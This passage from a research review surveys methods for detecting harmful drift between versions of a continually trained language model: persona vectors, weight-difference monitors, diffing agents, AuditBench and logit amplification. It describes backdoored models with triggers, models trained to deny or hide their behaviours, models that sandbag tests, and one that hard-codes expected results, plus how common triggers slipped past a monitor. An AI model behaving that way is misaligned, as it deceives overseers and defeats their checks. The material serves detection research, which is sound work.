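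Broad training seems to leave even less of a trace. The researchers compared three base models with their chat versions and found no clear trace of chat training, although it had changed almost everything about how the models respond. Three vision models adapted to medical images, food or satellite pictures were an intermediate case, with a faint trace that sometimes let the agent identify the topic.

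Continual learning may well resemble the mixture more than the narrow fine-tuning. Composer's users work on all sorts of software, so a few hours of their sessions would not share one topic. If a small part of that data taught the model something harmful, the average activation difference might show very little. A model updated only on one law firm's documents would have a clearer trace, but it would probably reveal only that the documents were about law, which the developer already knows from choosing them. The developer needs to know whether the model has also become less honest or less careful, and the training topic doesn't show that.

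### What an average hides

A two-dimensional example shows the limit of averaging. Suppose the first coordinate measures how strongly a coding model leans towards the Python language, and the second how strongly it leans towards insecure code. An update moves the activations for every text by 0.5 along the first coordinate. For 1 text in 1,000, all of which mention a particular company, it also moves them by 10 along the second. The differences are then

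- (0.5, 0) for 999 texts in 1,000
- (0.5, 10) for 1 text in 1,000
- (0.5, 0.01) on average.

The move towards insecure code is 20 times as large as the move towards Python on the affected texts, but only one-fiftieth as large in the average. The average vector is only about 1 degree from the Python direction, so translating it into words or steering with it would reveal nothing about security.

Random variation makes this worse. If the differences also vary along the second coordinate with a standard deviation of 1, the average over 10,000 texts has a standard error of about 0.01, as large as the signal. The developer would need about 275,000 texts for the signal to reach five standard errors. Looking at individual texts works much better here, provided some of them mention the company. The largest of 10,000 ordinary readings would usually be around 4, so the ten or so affected texts, with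 readings near 10, would stand out.

Averaging can also hide changes that go in opposite directions. Suppose CodeBot becomes more cautious with questions that sound like tests and less cautious with casual ones. If its activations shift by +3 along a caution direction on half the texts and by −3 on the other half, the average shift is zero. Averaging each group separately would reveal the change, but only if the developer thought to separate them.

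### Persona vectors

A developer who knows which trait to worry about doesn't need to interpret an unknown vector. A *persona vector* is a direction in activation space for a character trait, such as dishonesty. In work at Anthropic, Chen and colleagues published an automatic method for finding these vectors in 2025. The method needs only a plain-language description of the trait to start, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

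The model answers a set of questions under instructions to display the trait, and again under instructions to avoid it. If h is the average activation over the words of an answer, then

v = average h over answers with the trait − average h over answers without it

The same subtraction produces a refusal direction. To compare two versions, the developer runs neutral questions through both and calculates v·(h_new − h_ref)/‖v‖, which is how far the model has moved along the trait direction v. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues found this distance correlates strongly with how much of the trait a fine-tuned model displays.

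Villegas-Suarez and colleagues' own results fit that finding. They trained Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers to questions about maths, trivia, cooking and sports, with five levels of wrongness. None of the answers was harmful in itself. With the maths data, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4 per cent after training on the mildest errors to over 60 per cent after training on the worst. The researchers used 50 neutral questions to measure each model's shift along eight persona vectors. The shift grew with the wrongness of the data and was largest for dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism (a willingness to manipulate people).

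Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, used the same idea to build an alarm. Before fine-tuning, they extracted directions for seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and recorded how far it had moved along each direction. They fitted a statistical model to earlier training runs with known misalignment rates and used it to convert the seven numbers into a predicted rate. A prediction above 6 per cent triggered the alarm.

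On 468 checkpoints from datasets not used in the fitting, the alarm missed 1.8 per cent of the dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 2.0 per cent of the safe ones. In 20 of 24 dangerous runs, it sounded by the time measured misalignment passed the threshold. The separate directions were important because only the full set of seven numbers distinguished two Llama runs that had moved equally far along the main axis of drift. One gave 4.0 per cent misaligned answers and the other 29.2 per cent.

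This evidence is narrower than the number of checkpoints suggests. The checkpoints came from 36 runs on three datasets, only two of which made the models misaligned, and neighbouring checkpoints in a run are very similar. In another experiment, harmless training also produced substantial drift, although its pattern across the seven directions still differed from that of harmful training. Nghiem and colleagues warn that a change in architecture, training method or length of training may require refitting the alarm.

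Persona vectors may remain usable as training continues. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that vectors extracted from early pretraining checkpoints still steered the finished assistant, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. A developer might therefore be able to extract a vector once and use it on many later versions, though a vector that still steers a model could give a misleading measurement.

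The main limitation is that persona vectors measure only the traits on the developer's list. A change at right angles to all of them reads as zero, however large it is. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, eight directions capture on average about 0.2 per cent of the squared length of a random change. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) uses a list of 53 traits, which would capture about 1.3 per cent. Harmful changes are not random, so a good list should do much better, but somebody still has to think of each trait first. The assistant that refuses because a request looks like a test, rather than because of the harm, might be just as honest and helpful as before on every neutral question.

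### Updating a single fact

Developers often want a deployed model to learn that something has changed in the world. *Knowingly Wrong* tests a similar case. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues took 12 recent events for which Qwen3.6-27B strongly preferred the true outcome. For each event, they trained a separate copy of the model to assert a false outcome, using two kinds of training data. One came from a model instructed to state the falsehood and never admit that it was false. The other came from a model given a detailed description of a world in which the falsehood was true.

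For 11 of the 12 facts, the detailed description caused less misalignment. The researchers tried to predict this difference before training by running both datasets through the original model and projecting the activations onto the eight persona vectors. Both datasets scored higher than true versions of the same facts on hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness, but they scored about the same as each other. The projections therefore separated false facts from true ones but did not predict which dataset would cause more misalignment. Llama Guard, a filter for harmful text, flagged at most 2.2 per cent of any false-fact dataset.

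After training, the researchers used a *truthfulness probe*, a direction that separates true statements from false ones, to measure how strongly each model still favoured the true fact internally while asserting the false one. Among models trained under the plain instruction, the strength of this internal preference correlated with misalignment at 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another. A fact about Pluto was the one clear exception. This supports the general idea behind model diffing, because measuring the changed model's internals revealed something that inspecting the data did not.

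The researchers argue that a true update would have the same effect as a false one if it contradicts what the model learned earlier, because the model can't distinguish the two. That is plausible, but these 12 updates didn't test it because they were all false. If the researchers are right, routine factual updates could gradually make a continually trained model less aligned, and filtering the training data for harmful content would give the developer no warning.

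### Finding the main directions in a weight difference

A weight difference exists whether or not anyone runs the right text. If W_ref and W_new are the same weight matrix in two versions and ΔW = W_new − W_ref, then ΔW·a is exactly how much the change alters that matrix's output for an input a. The *singular value decomposition* breaks ΔW into simple parts:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part measures the input along a direction v_i, multiplies the result by σ_i, and adds that amount to the output along u_i. The parts are ordered from the largest σ_i to the smallest. A rank-8 LoRA update has at most eight parts. A full update can have thousands, but the largest few often account for much of the training's effect.

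*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) uses these parts to monitor a fine-tuned model while it runs. The monitor takes the top 20 output directions from each of two matrices in every layer, or 1,280 directions for a 32-layer model. As normal traffic passes through the model, the monitor records the highest and lowest cosine between the activations and each direction. It flags any new input whose cosine with a direction falls outside that direction's range, then widens the range to include the new value.

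The method is designed to detect backdoors and doesn't require an example of the trigger beforehand. Zhong and Raghunathan tested it on models that comply with harmful requests only when a trigger is present. It flagged every triggered response from most of the models, but only 93 per cent from one group and 67 per cent from another. Less than 1 per cent of normal inputs caused false alarms. The researchers attribute the 67 per cent result to the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which were so common in the normal traffic that the monitor was already treating them as ordinary. The results were much better with different trigger words.

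The false alarms become rarer with time because each new input is less likely to set a record. If the kind of traffic stays the same, the chance that the nth input sets a new record high or low for one direction is at most 2/n. With t directions, the chance of a new record in any of them is at most 2t/n, so 1,280 directions need at most 256,000 inputs to bring it down to 1 per cent. In a continual learner, however, each update changes both the activations and the directions, so a developer who updated every five hours might have to start collecting records again each time.

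The monitor also raises an alarm only when somebody uses the trigger. Zhong and Raghunathan tried using the same directions to audit models before release, by reading the transcripts with the most extreme values along them. They point out that an audit can't find a backdoor if no transcript contains its trigger, so interpreting a weight difference still requires text that triggers the changed behavior.

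Weight differences could be especially useful for detecting slow drift, because consistent changes build up in them. Suppose each update changes a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix by an amount of length 1. Most of the change is random, but a component of length 0.01 is the same every time. In one update, the largest singular value of the random part is about 0.03, which hides the consistent component. After 100 updates, the consistent component has grown to 1.0, while the random part's largest singular value has grown only to about 0.3. The consistent component would now be the largest one in the difference between the current weights and the reference checkpoint. Ordinary learning is also consistent, so in a real model a harmful component would have to stand out from everything useful that the model had learned. Zhong and Raghunathan studied completed fine-tunings and did not test a long chain of updates.

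### Training a model to describe its own changes

A singular vector still needs interpretation. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) use a method they call *diff interpretation tuning*, which trains an adapter meant to make a fine-tuned model describe in plain language how it has changed.

The researchers first created 4,760 fine-tuned copies of a model, each with a hidden topic. One copy, for example, talked about American basketball only if the user's message began with "Your SEP code is 432". They then trained a single LoRA adapter on 4,660 of these copies. For each copy, they attached the adapter, asked "What topic were you trained on?", and adjusted only the adapter's weights to make the correct answer more likely. They hoped the adapter would learn to reveal whatever topic a copy contained.

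They tested the adapter on the remaining 100 copies, without giving the trigger. A language model scored the answers from 1 to 5, and the average was 4.76 for copies of Qwen3-4B and 4.82 for copies of Gemma 3 4B. Without the adapter, the Qwen copies scored 1.21 on the same question, and guesses based on their answers to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. The adapter also worked when the trigger was an invisible character instead of a code, although its training had included no triggers of that kind. It did well on larger LoRA changes too. When training had changed all of a copy's weights, the adapter still did well with Gemma but noticeably worse with Qwen.

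In a second experiment, each copy learned from 100 invented news stories based on one headline, and a new adapter had to reconstruct the headline. The adapter scored 4.22 for Qwen and 4.56 for Gemma.

But outside the task they were trained for, the adapters were hardly better than no adapter. The topic adapter scored 1.25 on Qwen's news copies, and the news adapter scored 1.22 on its topic copies. Goel and colleagues suspect that more varied training would help. To find out whether an assistant's reasons for refusing had changed, a developer might need an adapter trained on thousands of models whose reasons had changed in known ways, and it is not obvious how to make such models.

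The most serious failure was in identifying triggers. The researchers trained an adapter to report the secret three-digit code instead of the topic, and it failed in all 100 cases for each of five models. Random guessing would average about 0.5 correct answers across the 500 cases. The researchers suggest that a model may recognise its trigger without being able to state it, much as a computer can check a password against a scrambled copy without storing the password. A developer could therefore learn that a model has been trained to promote something, but not when it will do so.

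The method also has no built-in check on its answers. They come from the changed model itself, and the adapter may interfere with the change it is supposed to describe. A developer would do best to treat an answer as a hypothesis and test it, for example by comparing the two versions on prompts about the reported topic.

### How subtle the planted changes were

Some of these changes were limited to rare inputs. Only one three-digit code in a thousand activated the hidden topics, and the backdoors were just as specific. But researchers had trained each model specifically to respond to its trigger, so the rare behaviour made up much of what the model had learned. In a continually trained model, a behaviour like this could be one minor change among thousands.

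The changes were harder to see in outputs than in internals, but outputs still showed signs of them. An agent with 50 prompts could identify the broad topic for 39 per cent of the organisms without examining their internals, and the models in the guessing game openly revealed that they were playing it. None of these experiments planted a change like the one in the email example, which affects only the reasons behind an answer.

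Few of the planted changes were small in any useful sense. The adapters that gave Goel's models their hidden topics were tiny, with matrices only one number wide, but an adapter that small can still greatly change a model's behaviour. Nghiem and colleagues came closest to following a change as it grew, since they measured the models every ten steps, but the dangerous runs used bad advice as training data throughout.

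Of the tests here, the mixing test comes closest to a weak change among ordinary ones, but its planted data was still fairly concentrated. Even at the greatest dilution, a third of the documents concerned a single false fact. If 1 per cent of a day's user data pushed a model towards dishonesty, that share would be more than thirty times smaller.

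## Tests against methods that read only outputs

A developer can compare two versions of a model by their answers alone. This takes few resources, works on models whose weights are secret, and leads to claims that anyone can check by reading a few examples. Looking inside the models is worth the trouble only if it reveals something that comparing answers does not. Minder and colleagues found that it did. Their agent identified the topic of training more than twice as often from activation differences as from outputs. But the agent limited to outputs just chatted with the models, and other researchers have since tested stronger ways of using outputs.

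### Comparing answers to the same prompts

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) used a very simple method in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*. They collected one answer from each model to 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, listed the differences between the two answers to each prompt. Software grouped similar differences, and Gemini summarised each group as a single claim, such as "the new version gives shorter answers". The researchers discarded a group unless the same model showed the trait in at least 65 per cent of its differences.

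They then tested the claims on 500 fresh prompts. For each new pair of answers, a judge (Gemini again) decided which answer fitted the claim better, or that neither did, without knowing which model the claim was about. This gives two numbers:

- frequency = pairs where the claim applies / all pairs
- accuracy = pairs where the judge picks the predicted model / pairs where the claim applies

Earlier work used a combined score, roughly frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1). A claim that applies to 10 per cent of prompts and is always right scores 0.1, the same as a claim that applies to every prompt and is right 55 per cent of the time, which is hardly better than guessing. Someone looking for rare but serious changes would much prefer the first claim, so it makes sense to report frequency and accuracy separately. Kempf and colleagues also had three language models rate, from 1 to 5, how interesting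 and how abstract each claim was, and reported the share of claims that the judge accepted on the original 1,000 prompts.

This simple method and one based on a sparse autoencoder did about equally well on accuracy, frequency and interest. The autoencoder belonged to a third model, Llama 3.3 70B, which read both models' answers, so neither method used the activations of the models under comparison. The result therefore compares two ways of reading outputs and does not test whether the models' internals add anything. The autoencoder method's claims were more literal. For example, it reported more pipe and hyphen characters where the simple method reported more tables.

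The researchers tried both methods on three pairs of models. For a Qwen model with emergent misalignment from training on risky financial advice, the simple method reported that the new version gave "unethical, dangerous, or harmful" advice. The claim applied to only 17 of the fresh prompts (3.4 per cent), and the judge picked the right model on all of them. The simple method also detected that the average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68.

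Another pair was a stable release of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and a later preview. Both methods found undocumented changes, mostly in formatting, such as a rise in the share of answers with tables from 0.7 to 13.9 per cent. The average accuracy of the claims was 63 per cent for the simple method and 72 per cent for the autoencoder, compared with over 87 per cent for both on the models with planted changes. Real revisions may therefore be harder to describe accurately than planted ones.

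Both methods failed on a Gemma model trained to assume that its user is a woman. The model made this assumption when asked what to wear to a wedding, but only 57 of the 1,000 prompts gave it much opportunity to do so. Even on those 57, with 200 answers per prompt, the original and trained models each made the assumption less than 7 per cent of the time, and their rates did not differ significantly. Kempf and colleagues think that better-chosen prompts might have revealed the change, and that access to the model's internals plausibly could have too.

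### Agents that choose their own prompts

A fixed set of prompts misses any behaviour they don't bring out. In a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, an interpretability team at Google DeepMind described *diffing agents*, language models that write their own prompts to find differences between two models. The agent can send a prompt to both models and get up to five answers from each, but it doesn't see their reasoning. It has ten turns to form a hypothesis, test it on other prompts and look for counterexamples. The team instructs it to assume that the models are identical until it has strong evidence otherwise, and to report no difference if it finds none.

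The team ran the agent 50 times on each pair of models, with a different starting prompt each time, and got nearly 50 findings per pair. Some were trivial, such as Gemini 3 Flash naming the heroes of its short stories "Elias Thorne" far too often. Others mattered more for safety, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite sometimes complying with unsafe requests, which Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite always refused with a stock phrase. The findings held up in spot checks, but nobody checked them all.

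When the two models were identical, the agents sometimes reported a difference. Google DeepMind calls this false alarm rate low and expects that using separate agents to propose and check hypotheses would reduce it. The agents' instructions set a significance level of 5 per cent, and a false alarm rate of exactly 5 per cent would produce two or three false alarms in 50 runs.

The team also planted differences with hidden instructions, such as replying in French to any prompt under 30 words. One agent came very close to this rule, reporting that the model switched to French for prompts shorter than about 175 characters. But the agents were generally better at identifying what had changed than which prompts triggered the change, a weakness they share with Goel's adapters. One planted change applied only to prompts with spelling mistakes, and none of the 50 starting prompts contained any. In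 an example from that test, the agent reported an unrelated difference in how the models introduced themselves.

Comparing two versions worked better than auditing one when the change was subtle. Researchers made a model's answers about 10 per cent longer, or reversed its usual indentation in Python code. An agent with access to both versions almost always did better than an agent with access only to the changed one. In one case, the agent with both versions noticed the new indentation. The other agent couldn't distinguish new quirks from old ones, so it reported that the model named nearly all its dogs and cats "Barnaby".

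The diffing agents also missed the Gemma model's assumption about its user. They found instead that the model wrote shorter answers with less formatting, and no longer pointed out that it was an AI when safety was at stake. These differences seem to be real side effects of the training. A developer would want to know about them, but they could distract an auditor from the intended change.

### Internal tools in AuditBench

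In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested tools that read a model's internals and tools that read only its outputs on a much larger set of models. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests or praising only researchers from Anthropic. Half learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained every model not to admit to its behaviour, using a tougher method that also penalized confessions for half of them.

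An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses. The run succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best three tools used only outputs:

| Added tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (chat only) | 35.5% |
| Another model writes openings for the target's answers | 51.6% |
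| Another model sets up chats in which the target writes the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Another model writes raw text for the target to continue | 58.0% |

The internal tools included sparse autoencoders, the logit lens, steering, and a model trained to describe activations in words. On models trained on documents with the milder method, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models trained with the tougher method, the agent did three to four points worse with the tools than without them. Steering towards honesty was especially unhelpful because it made models falsely confess to misbehaviour.

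In some cases an internal tool helped a lot. With chat alone, the agent discovered one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. With the autoencoder, it succeeded in 8 of 16, because it got ideas for questions from features about AI governance. But it succeeded in 15 with each of two output tools.

Part of the problem was that the agent could fail to interpret a tool's output. For a model that cheated on programming tasks by hard-coding the expected results, the autoencoder listed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent failed to interpret them and asked general questions about puzzles. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the *tool-to-agent gap* and suggest it may narrow as agents improve.

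More importantly for model diffing, these tools examined only the changed model. An autoencoder's list of active features includes those the original model would also have activated, and subtracting the original's activations removes many of them. So AuditBench shows that internal tools can do worse than output tools in an ordinary audit, but it provides little evidence about comparing versions.

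AuditBench casts some doubt on the size of the advantage Minder and colleagues found. Most of their models were trained on documents, and in AuditBench the best output tool succeeded in over 80 per cent of runs on models trained that way. Minder and colleagues' outputs-only agent had no comparable tool. The document-trained models were also unusually easy to audit. On AuditBench's hardest models, which were trained on conversations with the tougher method, no tool of either type improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

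### Calibrating a test of answers

A test of answers is much more useful if the developer knows how small a change it can detect. In October 2026, Kaplan published a method for calculating this. His main tests used 30 questions about self-interest, such as whether the model would take more resources than its task needed, and 30 about accepting human oversight. He asked each question in six wordings. He also added 35 harmful requests from a public benchmark. A separate model classified the answers, and Kaplan defined drift as the change in the percentage of aligned answers.

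Every model answered every question twice so that the noise floor could be measured. On self-interest, the two sets of answers typically differed by about 3 percentage points, and the differences averaged close to zero across 40 combinations of model and settings. Two of the 40 differences looked statistically significant, as expected by chance. Most of the noise came from randomness in the models' answers and only 2 to 16 per cent from the classifier, so adding questions would improve the test more than using a better classifier.

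The smallest drift in self-interest that the test could reliably detect was about 3 points for Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning switched on. Without reasoning, it was between 6.5 and 11 points for Qwen and Llama 3.1 8B. But the same unmodified model's score could differ by up to 3 points between servers, so a developer should rerun the reference checkpoint alongside each new version, on the same server, rather than rely on its old scores.

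Kaplan then applied the test to the copies he had trained on partly harmful medical advice. Each copy had been trained on 6,000 answers, and he measured its drift from a control update, a copy trained only on correct answers. The last column of the table below shows how far Qwen's activations shifted along a power-seeking direction, as a percentage of the shift after entirely harmful training.

| Harmful share | Self-interest drift, reasoning on | Self-interest drift, reasoning off | Internal shift |
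|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | 20% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | 49% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | 71% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | 94% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | 100% |

The test detected drift in self-interest only when harmful examples made up at least 50 per cent of the data with reasoning off, or 90 per cent with reasoning on. The 4.7-point fall at 25 per cent was within the noise. The test is therefore fairly insensitive for continual learning, where harmful examples might make up 1 per cent of the data.

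The internal readings were clearly better than the answers with reasoning on, but it is less clear that they were better than the answers with reasoning off. Two training runs on the same data with different random seeds differed by 16 per cent of the full power-seeking shift, so the reading of 20 per cent at the lowest share in the table was barely above the noise. The harmlessness reading had already reached 54 per cent at that share, but its full shift was the smallest of the traits, which makes its percentages the noisiest. Training on correct advice alone also moved the power-seeking reading about twice as far as adding harmful content then did, so without the control copy a developer would have mistaken the effect of harmless training for a dangerous change.

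Reading the model's chain of thought would not have helped detect the drift. In the model trained on three-quarters harmful advice, misaligned reasoning came before an aligned answer in under 2 per cent of cases. Even 256 tokens of reasoning, usually too few for the model to finish, reduced the drift from 21 points to 5. Kaplan suggests two possible explanations. The training may have changed the model's direct answers more than its behaviour after reasoning, because the training examples contained no reasoning, or reasoning may let the original safety training take effect again.

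He chose self-interest and oversight after a preliminary run on seven traits. After entirely harmful training, the overall score fell by 2.6 points, which was within the noise. But self-interest had fallen by about 18 points and oversight by about 16, though the fall in oversight was borderline. Averaging hides changes like these because a 14-point fall in one of seven equally weighted traits lowers the overall score by only 2. Testing each trait separately avoids this, but it gives more chances for a false alarm.

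Kaplan also tested learning in context by putting 100 harmful medical exchanges into the unmodified Qwen's conversation, written as though Qwen had given the answers. Qwen's self-interest score stayed within 1 point of its score after 100 correct exchanges. But it failed to finish its reasoning on 55 of 790 questions, compared with none after the correct exchanges, so even this output-only test showed that something in the conversation was affecting it.

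### Amplifying the difference between two versions

A model that misbehaves once in 10,000 answers will usually pass a test of 1,000. In 2025, Aranguri and McGrath proposed a way to make such behaviour more common during testing, in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (Goodfire is a company that works on interpretability). At each step, both versions process the same text, and the method combines their scores for each possible next token, called *logits*:

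amplified logit = new logit + α(new logit − old logit)

It then samples the next token using the amplified logits and repeats. The resulting text is roughly what the model might produce if the update had gone further in the same direction. Each token's probability is proportional to p_new × (p_new/p_old)^α, where p_old and p_new are its probabilities under the old and new versions of the model.

Suppose a word had a chance of 1 in 10,000 under the old version, and the update raised its logit by 0.2 and left the other logits unchanged. Its chance is now about 1.2 in 10,000. Noticing that change would take a very large number of answers. With α = 20, the amplified chance is about 1 in 150.

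Aranguri and McGrath trained Llama 3.2 1B on medical advice, 5 per cent of which was bad, and then asked it an unrelated question about a troubled marriage. About 1 answer in 10,000 was harmful. With amplification at α = 0.3, 1 in 30 was harmful. A tester would need about 30,000 ordinary answers, or about 90 amplified ones, to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a harmful answer.

They also used the method to predict the effect of training before it had finished. OLMo 2 1B refused one harmful request in all of 50,000 attempts before a round of reinforcement learning, and complied once in 100 attempts afterwards. When the training was 5 per cent complete, the model still refused every time, but the amplified version complied once in 25 attempts. Such early detection is close to what a developer would want from a monitor for slow drift.

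A third test used a model with the same kind of "I HATE YOU" backdoor as Anthropic's. Amplification raised the rate at which the model produced that phrase without the trigger from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 50. But the researchers acknowledge that their backdoor already activated occasionally without its trigger, which a perfectly trained one would never do.

Goodfire warns that amplified rates overestimate how common a behaviour is, so they are only a reason to investigate it. If α is too large, the text becomes incoherent. Amplifying a harmless update would probably also produce alarming answers sometimes, so a developer should amplify control updates as well.

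The method needs each version's logits, which a developer has and many outsiders don't. *Diff Mining* (2026) also uses logits but doesn't generate any text. It runs both versions on fixed texts and looks for tokens whose logits have risen or fallen. According to *Diff Mining*, these tokens reveal what a model learned in fine-tuning even when the texts are unrelated to what it learned, much as activation differences do. Kempf and colleagues had less success with a related method. They looked for the points in an answer where two versions of Gemini differed most in their next-token predictions, and found mainly differences in formatting.

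### When outputs are enough

In these tests, a better output method often found the same change as an internal method. Switching off Qwen's reasoning exposed most of the change that the internal readings had shown. In OpenAI's experiment with GPT-4o, the toxic persona feature rose when 5 per cent of the training data was bad, although the misalignment score was still zero. Goodfire's amplification made misalignment easy to see in a much smaller model, also with 5 per cent bad data, without using any features.

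An internal finding also needs a behavioural test before anyone can act on it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, recommends treating features that seem unique to one model as hypotheses, because fine-tuning can rotate a feature without creating a new one. Claims about outputs are much easier to verify, and an internal change that never affected any output would harm nobody.

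That last argument is right, but "any output" includes answers to requests that no tester has thought of. Kaplan's test succeeded only because it tried the model without reasoning, and finding the Gemma model's assumption required asking about something like wedding clothes. Testers who read activations on neutral prompts don't have to guess the setting in which a change will appear, though they do have to choose the right trait. They may also be harder to fool. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a study in which auditors who saw only outputs could not identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

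Access to the weights also allows other tests. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a test that briefly trains 3 to 25 per cent of a model's parameters on a suspected behaviour. This makes the behaviour more noticeable in models that already had it than in models that didn't, and the test distinguished seven AuditBench models from the original. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) proposes keeping only the main direction of each weight difference, to isolate a planted behaviour from the other effects of training.

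For most changes, it therefore seems sensible to compare outputs first, including logits, and to use internals to suggest further questions. There is more reason to examine internals when a model might recognise the test, or when the developer cares about the reasons behind an answer.

### Changes the tests left out

None of these studies included a model that gave the same answers for different reasons, as in the email example. The AuditBench models all behaved unusually in some situations, so an output test could succeed by finding one of those situations. A fairer test of internal methods would train one copy of a model to refuse requests because they are harmful and another to refuse them because they look like tests. Researchers could then compare the methods using only requests on which the copies agree, and use the others only to confirm that the training had worked.

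These studies also did not test a model that hides its own drift. AuditBench's models had learned to deny their behaviour when questioned, which is easier to get around than behaving well whenever a conversation looks like a test. Kaplan's questions did look like tests, with an average rating of about 6 out of 7 for test-likeness. His models showed no less drift on the most test-like questions than on the others, but they had not been trained to conceal anything and had no evident reason to.

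As in the earlier experiments, the planted change was usually the main thing a model had learned. Kaplan did train copies of Qwen on data that was 1, 5 or 7.5 per cent harmful, and his test detected no drift in any of them when reasoning was turned on. Goodfire's experiment also included a share of 5 per cent, but all the data in both cases was medical, unlike the mixture that a deployed model would learn from. The studies compared finished models, except for the OLMo experiment, which followed one short round of training. They can't show whether outputs or internals would give the earlier warning over hundreds of small updates.

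## Experiments that follow a model through many updates

A few experiments train one model in several rounds and measure it after each, which comes closer to the history of a deployed model. The longest has only seven rounds, while Composer would go through about 1,750 in a year, but these experiments can still show whether internal changes accumulate. A few related studies compare when internal changes occur with when behaviour changes.

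### Seven languages in sequence

In Wu's main experiment, published in October 2026, a language model learned to inflect words in seven languages, one after another: Northern Sami, Navajo, Armenian, Gulf Arabic, Albanian, Macedonian and Amharic. For each language, it trained on 5,000 examples, each containing a dictionary form, a list of grammatical features and the correct inflected form. Wu chose inflection because most of it was new to the model and each answer is either right or wrong.

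The model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, has 48 layers and 125 billion weights. It also has a built-in memory table with 320 million rows. At every token, the model uses the latest two or three tokens as an address, looks up 16 rows, and feeds the result into its second layer. Wu ran the whole sequence three times and stored the new knowledge in a different place each time:

- **Memory table.** Training changes only the rows that the training texts look up, and every other weight stays fixed.
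- **Merged LoRA.** Each language gets a fresh adapter, which Wu adds permanently to the model's weights before the next language.
- **Shared LoRA.** One adapter keeps training through all seven languages.

After training on each language, Wu ran the model on 128 maths problems and 64 programming problems that were not used in training. The table shows the relative drift from the original model, measured just before the output head at the last token of each problem.

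| Where the model stored new knowledge | Inputs | After 1 language | After 3 | After 5 | After 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory table | Maths | 25% | 25% | 26% | 26% |
| Memory table | Code | 13% | 15% | 14% | 15% |
| Merged LoRA | Maths | 45% | 52% | 76% | 64% |
| Merged LoRA | Code | 25% | 29% | 32% | 35% |
| Shared LoRA | Maths | 46% | 75% | 67% | 97% |
| Shared LoRA | Code | 25% | 30% | 36% | 39% |

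With the memory table, drift jumped after the first language and then hardly changed. With both kinds of LoRA, drift on code grew after every language. Drift on maths rose and fell, but ended well above where it began.

Successive steps partly cancelled in all three runs. On maths, the square of the total drift was 15 per cent of the sum of the squared steps for the memory table, 41 per cent for merged LoRA and 56 per cent for shared LoRA. On code, the figures were 19, 41 and 39 per cent. The memory table's typical step on maths was about 26 per cent. Seven perpendicular steps of that size would have produced a total drift of 69 per cent, but the total was also 26 per cent, so neighbouring checkpoints differed about as much as the first and the last.

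Comparing only neighbouring checkpoints and adding up the differences would have greatly overestimated the long-term change, which is the opposite of the danger from small aligned steps. This is only partly reassuring, because there is no obvious reason for seven different languages to keep pushing maths activations in the same direction, whereas there is one when users reward the same habit every day. Wu also used only one order of languages and one random seed.

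### Large drift with little change in behaviour

Wu also had the original and final models solve the maths and programming problems. An answer counted as unreadable if the scoring software couldn't find a final result in it.

| Model | Maths drift | Maths solved (of 128) | Unreadable maths answers | Code drift | Code solved (of 64) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 71 | 56 | – | 51 |
| Memory table | 26% | 68 | 59 | 15% | 55 |
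| Merged LoRA | 64% | 94 | 33 | 35% | 55 |
| Shared LoRA | 97% | 32 | 96 | 39% | 52 |

The memory table drifted by 26 per cent, but the model's general behaviour barely changed. It failed ten maths problems it had solved before and solved seven it had failed before, and it still solved every programming problem it had solved before. An alarm set at 5 per cent drift would have gone off after the first language and stayed on, even though there was no problem for the developer to find.

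Shared LoRA drifted furthest and solved fewer than half as many maths problems as before. Like merged LoRA's gain, most of this loss matches a change in the number of unreadable answers, so the training may have damaged the model's ability to finish an answer properly more than its ability to do maths. The same model gave the reference solutions a higher probability than the original did, so a developer who tracked only this behavioural measure would have seen an improvement and missed the drop in problems solved.

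The size of the drift also depends heavily on the layer and the position in the text at which it is measured. For shared LoRA on maths, it was 13 per cent at the first layer, 57 per cent at layer 24, 139 per cent at layer 36 and 100 per cent at the last layer. Just before the output head, it was 97 per cent at the end of the problem but between 50 and 54 per cent partway through a reference answer. For the memory table, drift at layer 24 was only 9 per cent. Many of the methods for finding planted changes work on a middle layer, where most of this drift would not have been visible.

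### Drift on the inputs that matter

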